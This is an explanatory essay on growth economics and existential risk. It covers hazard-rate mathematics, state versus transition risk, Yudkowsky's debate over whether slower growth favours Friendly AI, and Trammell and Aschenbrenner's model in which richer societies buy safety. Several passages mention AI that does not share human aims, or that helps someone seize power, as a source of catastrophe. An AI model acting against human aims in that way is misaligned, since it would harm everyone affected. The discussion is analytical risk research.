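# Economic growth, social stability and existential risk: would slower development make humanity safer?

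## What growth, stability and existential risk mean here

Economic growth is a sustained increase in what people produce and consume. It has paid for sanitation, hospitals and safer workplaces, and over the long run much of it comes from new knowledge. Some of that knowledge is dangerous. Twentieth-century science produced both antibiotics and nuclear weapons, and methods that help biologists design vaccines can also help someone design a pathogen. If growth also creates the means of extinction, should people who care about humanity's survival want it to be slower?

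Some economists and philosophers think slower development would make humanity safer, others disagree, and some think the speed hardly matters. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "risk", "growth" and "slower" to mean different things. Defining these terms clearly resolves much of the disagreement.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers. Such a loss differs from an ordinary disaster because it is permanent. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh that the Australian Treasury published, explains the difference with the sum that economists use to value the future. They multiply each year's discounted wellbeing by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and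 0 afterwards, and add up the results. A recession or a war lowers wellbeing for some years before people rebuild, whereas extinction sets every later year's figure to zero.

### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that humanity has survived so far. Suppose it is 0.1% a year. The chance of getting through one year is then 0.999, the chance of getting through two is 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. Multiplying all these survival chances together comes to the same thing as adding up the hazards and putting the total in an exponent:

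S = exp(−X)

Here X is the hazard rate added up over time (the area under its graph), and S is the chance of surviving that time. When X covers all future time, it is the cumulative risk, and S is the chance of long-run survival. X can be larger than 1, so it isn't a probability, but when X is small it is close to the probability of catastrophe. For example, an X of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe.

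If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, X is 0.1 over a century and 1 over a thousand years, so humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the century and a 37% chance of surviving the millennium. The first row below extends this calculation, and the other rows cover a hazard that falls or starts much lower.

| Hazard rate | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
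| 0.1% a year, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% now, half of that after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three | 93% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1% now, halving every century | 93% | 87% | 87% |
| 1 in 870,000 a year, constant | 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

A constant hazard, however small, eventually ends in catastrophe. A long future therefore requires the hazard to fall fast enough that its total over time stays finite. In the second row, the hazard keeps falling, but its total still grows without limit, so the chance of survival falls towards zero. In the third row, the hazard falls fast enough, and the chance of survival levels off near 87%.

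That last distinction matters a great deal in the mathematics but perhaps less in practice. Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that the Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years. On the second row's path, humanity would still have about a 20% chance of surviving that long. The importance of a result that survival is "impossible" therefore depends on the period it covers.

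The 0.1% figure is more a convention than a measurement. It comes from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, and the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set up their simulation in *Existential Risk and Growth* so that today's hazard would match it. The 1 in 870,000 figure is better supported. It is an upper bound on the yearly risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019 from the record of large natural catastrophes and the typical survival of other mammal species. If Stern's figure is anywhere near right, people now generate nearly all of the risk, which is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural risk out of their calculations. By long-run survival they mean that humanity never destroys itself, and they accept that a natural cause will eventually end it.

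The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, which would be about 0.18% a year if the risk were spread evenly. According to Leigh's lecture, Ord attributes about ten percentage points of the total to AI that does not share human aims and about three to engineered pandemics. The risk is probably uneven, because both dangers depend heavily on technology that is still developing. It could be well below Ord's average this year and well above it in some later decade, which leaves open whether reaching that decade sooner or later would make any difference.

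### State risk and transition risk

Whether slower development would make a difference depends on where the hazard comes from. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition, so the total risk grows with the time spent in it. The standard example is two nuclear powers with missiles aimed at each other. If the standoff carries a 0.1% chance of all-out catastrophe each year, the risk is about 5% over fifty years and about 10% over a hundred.

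A transition risk is one that humanity runs once, when it develops or introduces something new. For example, the first release of a technology that nobody has been able to test at full scale might have a 5% chance of going fatally wrong. If the release is delayed by thirty years and nobody uses that time to make it safer, the chance is still 5%.

The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk*, which calls transition risks "step risks", credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* but notes some earlier mentions. According to the entry, state risks give a reason, other things equal, to leave the dangerous condition soon, while transition risks create no presumption for or against delay, because the effect of delay depends on what people would do with the time.

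Many technologies carry both transition risks and state risks. In slides for a conference talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) list work in a frontier virology laboratory as a transition risk, since the experiment might go wrong. Once the method is public, the widespread ability to make a dangerous virus is a state risk that lasts until somebody finds a defence.

Sources disagree about whether state risks or transition risks make up more of the total. The EA Forum entry infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks are typically state risks, while human-made risks are much larger in total and tend to be transition risks. The inference is loose, because nuclear arsenals are human-made but pose a state risk, since the danger depends on how long they stand ready. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports that he similarly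 judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. This is a large part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable. The notes also record an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers see no trace of civilisations spreading among the stars, so something may be stopping them. A hostile AI would probably spread visibly too, so the danger might lie in something that comes before AI, and remaining at that earlier stage would then be less safe than Bostrom supposed.

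### Five things that "slower" can mean

People who argue for or against slowing growth may have any of these in mind:

- A recession. Output drops for a year or a few and then recovers. Laboratories may lose money and staff, but nobody forgets how to do anything, and the long-run path of technology changes little.
- A lower growth rate, or deceleration. The world moves through the same sequence of technologies and takes longer over each stretch. At 2% a year the level of technology doubles in 35 years, and at 1% it takes 70.
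- A one-time delay. Everything arrives a year late, and from then on progress runs at its old speed. This is the mirror image of a thought experiment in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay in which Ord imagines a short burst of progress that moves "the entire internal clock of civilisation forward a year".
- Permanent stagnation. Technological growth stops completely and never resumes.
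- Restraint in one field. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a current example: the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. How much such a policy would slow the whole economy depends on how much growth the delayed technology would have brought.

The five have quite different consequences for survival, so an argument about one often fails for another. For example, if existing technology carries any state risk, stagnation means living with that hazard forever, and the first row of the table shows the result. That argument does not apply to a one-year delay, which adds only one year of exposure. If instead all of the risk is transition risk, stagnation avoids it, because nothing new is ever introduced.

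A severe setback is another possibility, though nobody proposes it as a policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well be lower then, but the survivors would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the past century's other dangers again. If this happened enough times, one of those dangers would presumably prove fatal.

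### Output, technology and stability

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what an economy produces in a year. Technological progress is an increase in what people know how to do. GDP usually rises with technological progress, so "growth" often refers to both, but either can happen without the other. When a poor country builds power lines and clinics with methods that rich countries have used for decades, world GDP rises without adding to what humanity knows how to do. A new technique for altering viruses might add almost nothing to GDP but raise the hazard rate considerably. Leigh complains that the national accounts omit this risk entirely, so a country that doubled both its GDP and its extinction risk would look like a success.

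Technology affects humanity's chances of survival by changing which catastrophes and defences are possible, while output can fund safety, among other things. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model treats the two separately. Technology sets the most that people could consume, but they may choose to consume less to lower the hazard, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for a system to detect pandemics.

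"Technology" in such models also includes both pathogens and vaccines. When economists speak of acceleration, they mean moving faster through the whole sequence of technologies in its usual order. Ord's thought experiment moves institutions and moral norms forward along with the science. Real policies rarely speed everything up evenly. A government that doubles its research budget speeds up some fields more than others, and has no obvious way to make diplomacy mature faster to match.

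Social stability has no agreed definition in this literature. Here it means the absence of major war, state collapse and violent or lawless changes of power. By this definition, a country that votes its government out is stable, and so is a dictatorship that nobody overthrows, so a stable country may still be badly governed. Stability also differs from safety. Two nuclear powers at peace are stable, but their arsenals are still dangerous, and humanity survived the Second World War, when the modern world was at its least stable. The idea that stability lowers existential risk is therefore a causal claim that needs evidence. So is the separate idea that growth makes societies more stable, since growth may also destabilize them.

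### How the question developed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace the worry back at least to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report for the Club of Rome that warned about resources and pollution. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in the 1980s, and the astronomer Carl Sagan, in the 1990s, wrote that humanity was passing through an unusually dangerous period that it might outlive. Writers now use "time of perils" for the hypothesis that existential risk is high at present and will later fall to a very low level. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defined the subject, and in a paper the following year he argued that anyone who counts future lives should care far more about whether humanity reaches a good future than about how soon. Formal economic work came later. In 2016 Charles Jones modelled new technologies as rounds of Russian roulette, and in 2020 Aschenbrenner modelled growth together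 with spending on safety and concluded that faster growth could raise risk at first and still improve the odds in the long run. The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI development brought the issue into politics in 2023, and most new models since then have been about AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. They find that giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival earlier, but raises the risk in some conditions and lowers it in others.

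Some people think growth should be slower, because work on safety needs time that rapid progress does not leave. By contrast, Aschenbrenner argues in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, that stagnation is the risky choice and growth is the way to safety. In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude more cautiously that the growth rate which minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Others think the pace of growth affects when the dangers arrive but not the chance of surviving them. Still others care less about speed than about peace and working governments. Many people who want caution would leave growth in general alone and slow only the dangerous technologies while speeding up the protective ones, a policy called differential technological development.

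## The case for slower growth: safety work needs time

The most direct argument for slower growth concerns AI. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, compared a world that grows at 1% a year with one that grows at 4%, and tentatively concluded that the slower one has better prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky had by then been writing about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. "FAI" is short for Friendly AI, his name for an AI that can improve itself far beyond human ability and still keeps goals that are good for people. An unfriendly AI has the same power without such goals. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

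1. Whether the long-run future goes well depends mainly on which kind of AI people build first.
2. The likeliest obstacle to Friendly AI is that the research is serial, meaning that each insight has to wait for the one before it. In particular, nobody has a theory of how an AI could rewrite itself repeatedly without its goals drifting.
3. Unfriendly AI needs less insight. Developers can cobble it together from many pieces, so they can divide the work among more people.
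4. Unfriendly AI probably also gains more from raw computing power.
5. Faster growth brings more people, money and computers to both efforts.

A made-up example illustrates the argument. Suppose the theory behind Friendly AI needs four insights, and each takes five years once the previous one is in place, so the theory takes twenty years however many people work on it. Suppose unfriendly AI needs 10,000 researcher-years of work that people can divide freely. With 500 researchers, it also takes twenty years. If faster growth doubles the staff on both sides, unfriendly AI arrives after ten years, when only two of the four insights are in place. This is why Yudkowsky preferred a world in which unfriendly AI would arrive by default in 2055 to one in which it would arrive in 2035. He expected people to reply that growth also pays for safety research and produces more geniuses to do it. He answered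 that the same growth pays for the much larger amount of work that leads to unfriendly AI.

He did not propose slowing the economy. He expected any such attempt to have very little effect, and thought many of the ways to try it risky. He asked instead whether a conscientious person who happened to get a chance to speed up growth should take it. He had grown up believing that growth accounts for a large part of human welfare, and he still thought this a good approximation for any future without a race of this kind. He was comparing faster and slower routes to the same level of development, not a rich world and a poor one. In the comments he asked readers to imagine that the world had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003, because the century from 1913 had taken ten fewer years, and to consider whether it would then be better or worse prepared for AI.

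### Grace, Christiano and Dai reply

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, granted Yudkowsky's other premises but thought he had the effect of growth backwards. She argued that if the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one person can do in sequence work that several would have done in parallel. A researcher with a robotic car and fewer chores in effect has a longer working life before a newcomer takes over and starts from ignorance. On this view, growth gives people more usable time, and serial research benefits most.

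Grace's reply works for growth that makes each researcher more productive, but less well for growth that draws more researchers and computers into a field. It also depends on growth making thinking easier. Grace herself said that if growth speeds up most activities but not people's ability to think and prepare, that would be a separate argument for Yudkowsky's conclusion.

Paul Christiano, who later led a safety team at OpenAI, objected that the argument needs five things to be true: the kind of AI that is built decides the future, it will arrive fairly soon, its safety depends on a theory of stable goals, that theory is hard because the work must be done in sequence, and a 1% boost to this year's economy noticeably changes how much of the research is done in parallel. He gave none of them more than even odds, and put the chance that all five are true below 1%. Even if they were, he guessed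 that a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future about 0.002% worse. The expected loss is then 0.00002%, and he thought the benefit of growth through a lower risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger.

Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many conditions and leaving out the other routes. A list of everything a moon landing supposedly required would have made the landing look impossible. He dismissed the condition about timing as irrelevant and merged the two about theory into one. He then gave odds of between 5:1 and 10:1 that the kind of AI decides the future, between 2:1 and 4:1 that safe AI is the more serial problem, and at least 10:1 that growth affects AI work. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives between 50% and 66%, so the two men's estimates differed by a factor of more than fifty.

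Yudkowsky also said that only the sign of the effect mattered for his question, not its size. That is true if growth has no other important effect on survival. If it has several, a conscientious person can conclude very little from a tiny harm through AI research, and Christiano's argument seems stronger here. Yudkowsky admitted that the other effects might conceivably reverse the sign, but he wanted at least one plausible example.

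Wei Dai, a computer engineer, reached Yudkowsky's conclusion without relying on serial research. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, while the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 36. In both cases, people have done only 100 of the 2,000 units of safety work by then. Growth doesn't reduce the amount of safety research done, but it leaves 64 fewer years in which something else might change the odds. Yudkowsky added that the most likely source of such a change was the community of people worried about AI, which was growing faster than the economy. Another commenter pointed out that this community's growth probably depends partly on the economy too, though less than one for one.

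Dai became less sure that slower growth was better, and wrote that he had been assuming it without thinking about it enough. Yudkowsky said the debate had also led him to question the conclusion, but not yet to reject it.

### How the premises have fared

The premise about computing power has held up best, at least for developers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that bigger runs produce better models. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds each year. However, they reject the idea that the outcome depends only on a race between safe and unsafe AI, because even an AI that does what its developers want could help someone seize power or build new weapons.

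Yudkowsky's view of safety research has held up less well. Companies built powerful models without waiting for a theory of stable self-improvement, and much safety work now consists of testing those models, studying their internal workings and training them to behave safely. Many people can do this work at once, and it uses a lot of computing power. Much of it could not begin until the models existed, so building them later would not have given researchers more time to work with them.

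*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a version of the argument that fits this kind of research better. If developers move faster, they surpass the most capable model sooner, so researchers have less time to study it and know less about safety at every level of capability. This holds even if safety work is no more serial than other AI work, provided that faster development doesn't speed up safety research in proportion. Automation now makes that uncertain, because AI systems can do safety research as well as capabilities research. But according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. An automated researcher can more easily tell whether a change made a model faster than whether it made the model trustworthy.

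Developers can't divide their own work without limit either. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run. A million automated researchers would also need ways to avoid repeating one another's work and to combine their results. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can be split up, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same period to see when extra agents stop helping. Yudkowsky's premise that safety research is more serial than capabilities research remains a guess, but running this test on a problem of each kind would provide direct evidence about it.

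The weakest premise in this argument may now be that general economic growth has much effect on when AI arrives. If spending on AI computing moved in proportion to the economy, a world 10% poorer would have 10% less computing power for its largest training run. With that computing power growing 4.5-fold a year, it would make up the difference in under four weeks. The delay would be longer if investors in a poorer world were also less willing to fund risky projects, or once AI spending took up so much of the economy that it could no longer grow faster than the economy as a whole. But for most of the period since 2013, an extra percentage point of world growth probably had very little effect on when AI arrives.

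### Cheap energy, housing and skilled immigration

Some growth policies would affect AI more than they affect the economy as a whole. *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, a short online essay from early 2022, names three: cheap power from new nuclear and renewable plants, denser housing in places like the San Francisco Bay Area, and easier immigration for skilled workers. Cheap power makes experiments cheaper. Housing and immigration let more talented people work near one another, and the resulting prosperity attracts investment. If these policies bring advanced AI sooner, and the lost time hurts safety more than the extra researchers help it, then policies that most economists would welcome make catastrophe more likely. The "valley" in the title is a period of greater danger that a society could enter by becoming wiser about growth before it became wise about AI.

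One reply the essay lists is that people who worry about AI may have too little influence over housing or energy policy for their position to matter. Another is that if advanced AI is very close, new power stations will come too late to affect it, and if it is very far off, decades of stagnation are a lot to accept for a little extra time, especially if stagnation leads to political collapse. A third is that a society that can fix its housing and energy policy might also be better at handling AI. The writer was not much impressed by these replies, but found the conclusion distasteful and suspected that something was missing.

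Of the three policies, energy fits the argument most clearly, because it powers large experiments, which probably advance capabilities more than safety. The case is much less clear for immigration. A researcher who moves to California leaves a job somewhere else, so the world gains only the extra work that comes from better colleagues and equipment. Some of those who move will also work on safety. Housing falls in between, because it makes room for both capabilities and safety researchers, and for many people who have nothing to do with AI.

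### Safeguards on a fixed clock

The more general worry, which applies to pathogens and nuclear weapons as much as to AI, is that humanity's power grows faster than its wisdom. Isaac Asimov lamented that science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom. On this view, growth is harmful when it brings dangers sooner without also speeding up the safeguards against them, such as wisdom, institutions or protective research.

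MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years of history squeezed into ten. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People still think and talk at their normal speed, so for them it would be like living through the century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude only that decision-makers would struggle to keep up with rapid progress, not that it would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace.

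Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose own results mostly favour growth, give a simple mathematical case in which the worry is correct. Let the hazard rate be A × x. Here A is the level of technology, which makes the world more dangerous as it rises, and x is an index of everything that protects people, with a lower x meaning better protection. Over time t the two change like this:

A = (1 + t)^k  and  x = (1 + t)^−2

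The number k says how fast technology advances. Protection improves with the calendar and takes no notice of k. The hazard is then (1 + t)^(k−2), and the cumulative risk is:

X = 1/(1 − k), as long as k is below 1

If technology stands still (k = 0), X is 1 and the chance of long-run survival, exp(−X), is 37%. At k = 0.5, X is 2 and the chance falls to 13.5%. At k = 0.9, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. If k is 1 or more, X is infinite and the chance is zero.

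Stagnation is therefore safer than any growth in this example, because protection keeps improving forever without new technology. If the hazard depends on technology alone, a permanent halt is fatal. Assuming such continual improvement is a lot to assume, since treaties may get better without new technology but vaccines won't.

A small change to the example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each 1% rise in A also lowers x by about b%, on top of what the calendar does. The formula for cumulative risk becomes X = 1/(1 − k(1 − b)), and the chances of long-run survival are:

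| Speed of technology | b = 0 (fixed clock) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| k = 0.5 | 13.5% | 26% | 37% | 51% |
| k = 1 | 0% | 13.5% | 37% | 61% |
| k = 1.5 | 0% | 2% | 37% | 67% |

Growth is harmful whenever b is below 1. The case for slower growth therefore holds even if safeguards respond to growth, as long as they respond less than dangers do, while the case for faster growth requires them to respond more.

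### Which safeguards keep to the calendar

Generational turnover comes closest to having a pace that doesn't depend on economic growth. Growth does not make people age faster, and since it tends to lengthen their lives, it probably slows turnover. But turnover protects people only if the newcomers have better ideas than those they replace. Christiano counted ageing and death among the things that make the world worse at solving its problems, because experts' knowledge is lost when they die.

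Treaties support this argument only in part. Twenty-three years passed between the first atomic bomb and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, which suggests that diplomacy is slow whatever the economy does. Yet the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, because the crisis had made the danger vivid. Faster development would bring such warnings sooner, and might bring agreements sooner too. Technology can also speed up part of the work. The American and Soviet governments set up a direct line in 1963 because messages had taken hours to get through during the crisis, though the line did not shorten the time leaders need to think or to trust each other.

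Some delays are fixed only by rules that people made. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the American regulator's main meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in 2020, which took place almost a month after the trial results came out, perhaps partly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. Earlier progress in biology had helped scientists produce the vaccine in record time, but it did not shorten the notice period. Legislators could shorten that period in an emergency.

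The effect of moral change on safety is less clear. Growth improves education and communications, which help new moral ideas spread. But the ideas that spread over the last century included fascism and Maoism as well as universal human rights, so moral change, whether fast or slow, is a safeguard only if it goes in the right direction.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning about a technology's dangers by doing, in which people find out what it does by using more of it, from learning by waiting, in which the facts emerge as time passes. If a side effect takes ten years to appear, having more users won't reveal it sooner. If people learn most of what matters by doing, going slowly mainly postpones the lesson, but if they learn it by waiting, going slowly lets them learn it before they commit to something they can't undo. Going slowly also leaves time to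 write laws and develop remedies, which Koh and Sanguanmoo treat as a separate benefit.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works out when waiting for more safety research does more good than harm. In its model, safety knowledge, S, builds up each month, and the hazard at any moment is the danger of the current technology, including both state risk and transition risk, multiplied by exp(−S). Slower development lets people learn more about safety before they reach each new level of capability, but it also exposes them to existing systems for longer. In the main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts all later hazard by almost two thirds, and extending the most dangerous stretch of AI development from 18 months to 69 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

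Those figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the productivity of safety research to match another of the project's judgements. If existing systems posed a constant state risk and training new ones posed none, slower development would increase the danger in this model, even though safety research continued throughout. The result depends on how much protection a month of research provides, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured. If it provided almost none, slower development would only prolong people's exposure to existing systems.

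## The case for faster growth: less time in danger and more money for safety

Slower research would not eliminate nuclear weapons or methods for altering viruses, so humanity would keep facing today's risks for as long as it stayed near today's level of technology. In his essay for Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner wrote that if growth stopped, "we would simply stagnate at this high level of risk" until a nuclear war or an environmental catastrophe doomed humanity. He argued that growth would get people through the dangerous period sooner and make them rich enough to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner built both claims into a mathematical model, and in the 2024 version they analyze each one separately.

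### Less time at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that the hazard rate, h(A), depends only on the level of technology, A. This rate reflects everything people can do at that level, both harmful and protective. It may rise and fall in any pattern as technology advances, but it never reaches zero.

The obvious way to add up cumulative risk is year by year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up by level of technology instead. The time people spend crossing a small stretch of technology is the length of that stretch divided by the speed at which technology is advancing, so:

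X = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A) / (speed at A) dA

Speed appears only in the denominator on the right-hand side, so faster growth makes the total smaller. It shortens the time people spend at each level without changing which levels they pass through or how dangerous each one is.

In a made-up example, technology passes through three stretches, each taking 50 years to cross. The hazard is 0.1% a year in the first stretch, 0.4% in the second, 0.1% in the third and negligible after that. Cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.30, which gives a 74% chance of long-run survival. If technology moves twice as fast, each stretch takes 25 years, cumulative risk falls to 0.15 and the chance of survival rises to 86%.

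For a long time, though, the faster world does worse. It enters the most dangerous stretch after 25 years instead of 50, and by year 50 it has run a cumulative risk of 0.125, against 0.05 in the slower world. The two totals are equal in year 75. By then the faster world has passed through its period of risk, while the slower one still has 25 years at 0.4% and 50 years at 0.1% ahead of it. People living in the faster world's first 50 years would be right that growth was making their own lives more dangerous, even though it was improving humanity's chances overall.

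If the hazard never falls, or falls too slowly, the total hazard X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration then makes no difference, because removing a few years' risk from an infinite total leaves it infinite. A permanent acceleration can help. Suppose the hazard is proportional to 1/A. If A grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls like 1/t and its total is infinite, but if A grows like t², the hazard falls like 1/t² and its total is finite. Stagnation makes the total infinite, and catastrophe certain, even if continued growth would have given humanity a chance of surviving.

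A temporary boom, unlike a lasting advance, does not get people through the dangerous period sooner. If technology rises above its usual path for a year and then drops back, people spend that year at a higher level of technology and then continue as before. While the hazard is rising with technology, such a boom increases cumulative risk, and a short recession with a full recovery reduces it. Even a lasting rise in the level of technology can do harm if technology is about to stand still for a long time, because people then spend the standstill at a more dangerous level.

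Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out two limits to this part of their argument. It applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, so it fails if safeguards arrive on a fixed schedule however fast the economy grows. It also gives no reason to think the hazard will ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, they write, people who speed it up are acting "on the blind hope that the associated risk trend eventually reverses".

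### Buying safety with consumption

To see whether the trend might reverse, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let people pay for safety:

C = A × x  and  hazard = d × A^α × x^β

A is now also the most that people could consume, and C is what they do consume. The share x lies between 0 and 1, and people lower it by giving up consumption for safety. The constant d sets the overall scale of the danger, α measures how strongly technology affects the hazard when x stays the same, and β measures how strongly x affects the hazard.

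With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same. But if people keep their consumption where it was and spend all the extra output on safety, x halves, x² falls to a quarter, and the hazard falls to half its old level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a richer society can always buy a lower hazard without consuming less. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls towards zero, and the pace of growth has no effect on survival.

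Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater than 1, which means that the first safety measures achieve more than later ones. Their evidence is an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut that decade's existential risk from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Spending about 0.06% of world consumption would therefore reduce the risk by 5%, which implies a β of at least 87. The estimate is a judgement, and the 1.85% derives from Ord's guesses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude from it only that β is above 1, which would still hold if the spending were fifty times less effective.

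An imaginary planner then chooses x at every moment to maximize expected wellbeing, giving less weight to wellbeing the later it comes. The choice depends on gamma (γ), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth 50% of what it was if gamma is 1, 35% if gamma is 1.5, and 25% if gamma is 2.

The planner gives up consumption until the last 1% given up costs as much wellbeing now as it saves by making the loss of the future less likely. In symbols:

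C^(1−γ) = β × hazard × v

Here v is the expected value of humanity's future. The left side measures what people gain from consuming proportionally more, and the right side measures the harm they do by raising the hazard.

When people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and have a less valuable future to protect. Even if they consume everything, the last dollar they consume is worth more to them than the safety it could buy, so the planner buys no safety and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and their future becomes more valuable. Eventually a dollar spent on safety is worth as much as a dollar consumed, and from then on the planner buys more and more safety.

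This rise and fall in the hazard is called an existential risk Kuznets curve. The economist Simon Kuznets suggested in the 1950s that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop, and later economists applied the idea to pollution. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version, each advance in technology makes the world more dangerous unless people respond, so the hazard falls only because people give up some consumption to reduce it. Expecting faster growth also helps before the growth arrives, because it gives people a more valuable future to protect.

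This is a poor argument for leaving dangerous technology unregulated. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that growth lowers risk largely by bringing severe regulation sooner, and they distinguish their conclusion from the hostility to AI regulation in Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). With α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and technology growing at 2% a year, the planner eventually lowers x by 1.2% a year and lets consumption grow by only 0.8%. Over a century, this cuts x by about 70%. With some other hazard formulas, the planner stops consumption growth altogether while technology keeps advancing.

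### Why survival requires gamma above 1

Rearranging the planner's condition shows what determines the hazard once safety spending has begun:

hazard = C^(1−γ) / (β × v)

If gamma is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. Suppose consumption of 1 makes life just worth living and counts as zero wellbeing. With gamma at 1.5, wellbeing is 1 when consumption is 4, 1.8 when it is 100, and never reaches 2. The value of the future therefore levels off, while extra consumption keeps losing value. The planner gives up more and more consumption for safety, the hazard falls exponentially, and the total hazard over all time is finite.

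If gamma is below 1, wellbeing can rise without limit. The future becomes more valuable, but so does a proportional increase in consumption, and the two effects cancel out. The hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe eventually follows. Faster growth can then shorten humanity's expected survival, because a society that stayed at a primitive level might have faced a lower hazard. If gamma is exactly 1, the hazard falls like 1/t, too slowly for its total over time to stay finite.

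Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate and note that estimates up to 2 are standard in macroeconomics, so the usual figures are above the threshold, but not by much. Economists estimate them from how people save, invest and work. Those choices involve fairly small changes in income, so they provide little evidence about people hundreds of times richer than anyone today, on whom the long-run result depends.

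Growth also has to continue for safety to be permanent, though it need not stay exponential. With the values above, technology must grow faster than t^5, which after a thousand years means a little more than 0.5% a year. At a steady 2%, people after a thousand years could consume nearly 500 million times as much as today, though physical limits may well stop growth before then. If growth stopped after those thousand years, the hazard would stay at a few thousandths of a percent a year, and catastrophe would probably come within some tens of thousands of years, a period far longer than recorded history.

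### What a ten-year leap is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with gamma at 1.5, growth and the discount rate both at 2% a year, and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. Their starting year corresponds to 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the hazard rises for about another 25 years, to a little under 0.2% a year, and then falls slowly. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

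Only about a tenth of the remaining risk comes before the hazard peaks. The rest comes during a long decline, in which the hazard eventually falls by about 0.4% a year and so takes some 170 years to halve. If the simulation is roughly right, the time of perils lasts for centuries.

If technology jumped ten years ahead overnight, people would skip a decade in which the hazard would have risen from 0.10% to 0.12% a year. Cumulative risk would fall by 0.011, and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

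This gain is small for such an enormous change. A policy that added a tenth of a percentage point to growth for ten years would bring technology forward by about six months and raise the chance of survival by about 0.03 percentage points. Someone who cares about all future generations might still value that highly, but a side effect could easily outweigh it. If the ten-year leap left the hazard just 3% higher at every later level of technology, perhaps because governments had missed a decade of practice at managing new dangers, the whole gain would disappear. By comparison, a 10% cut in the hazard at every date would raise the chance of survival by almost 3 percentage points.

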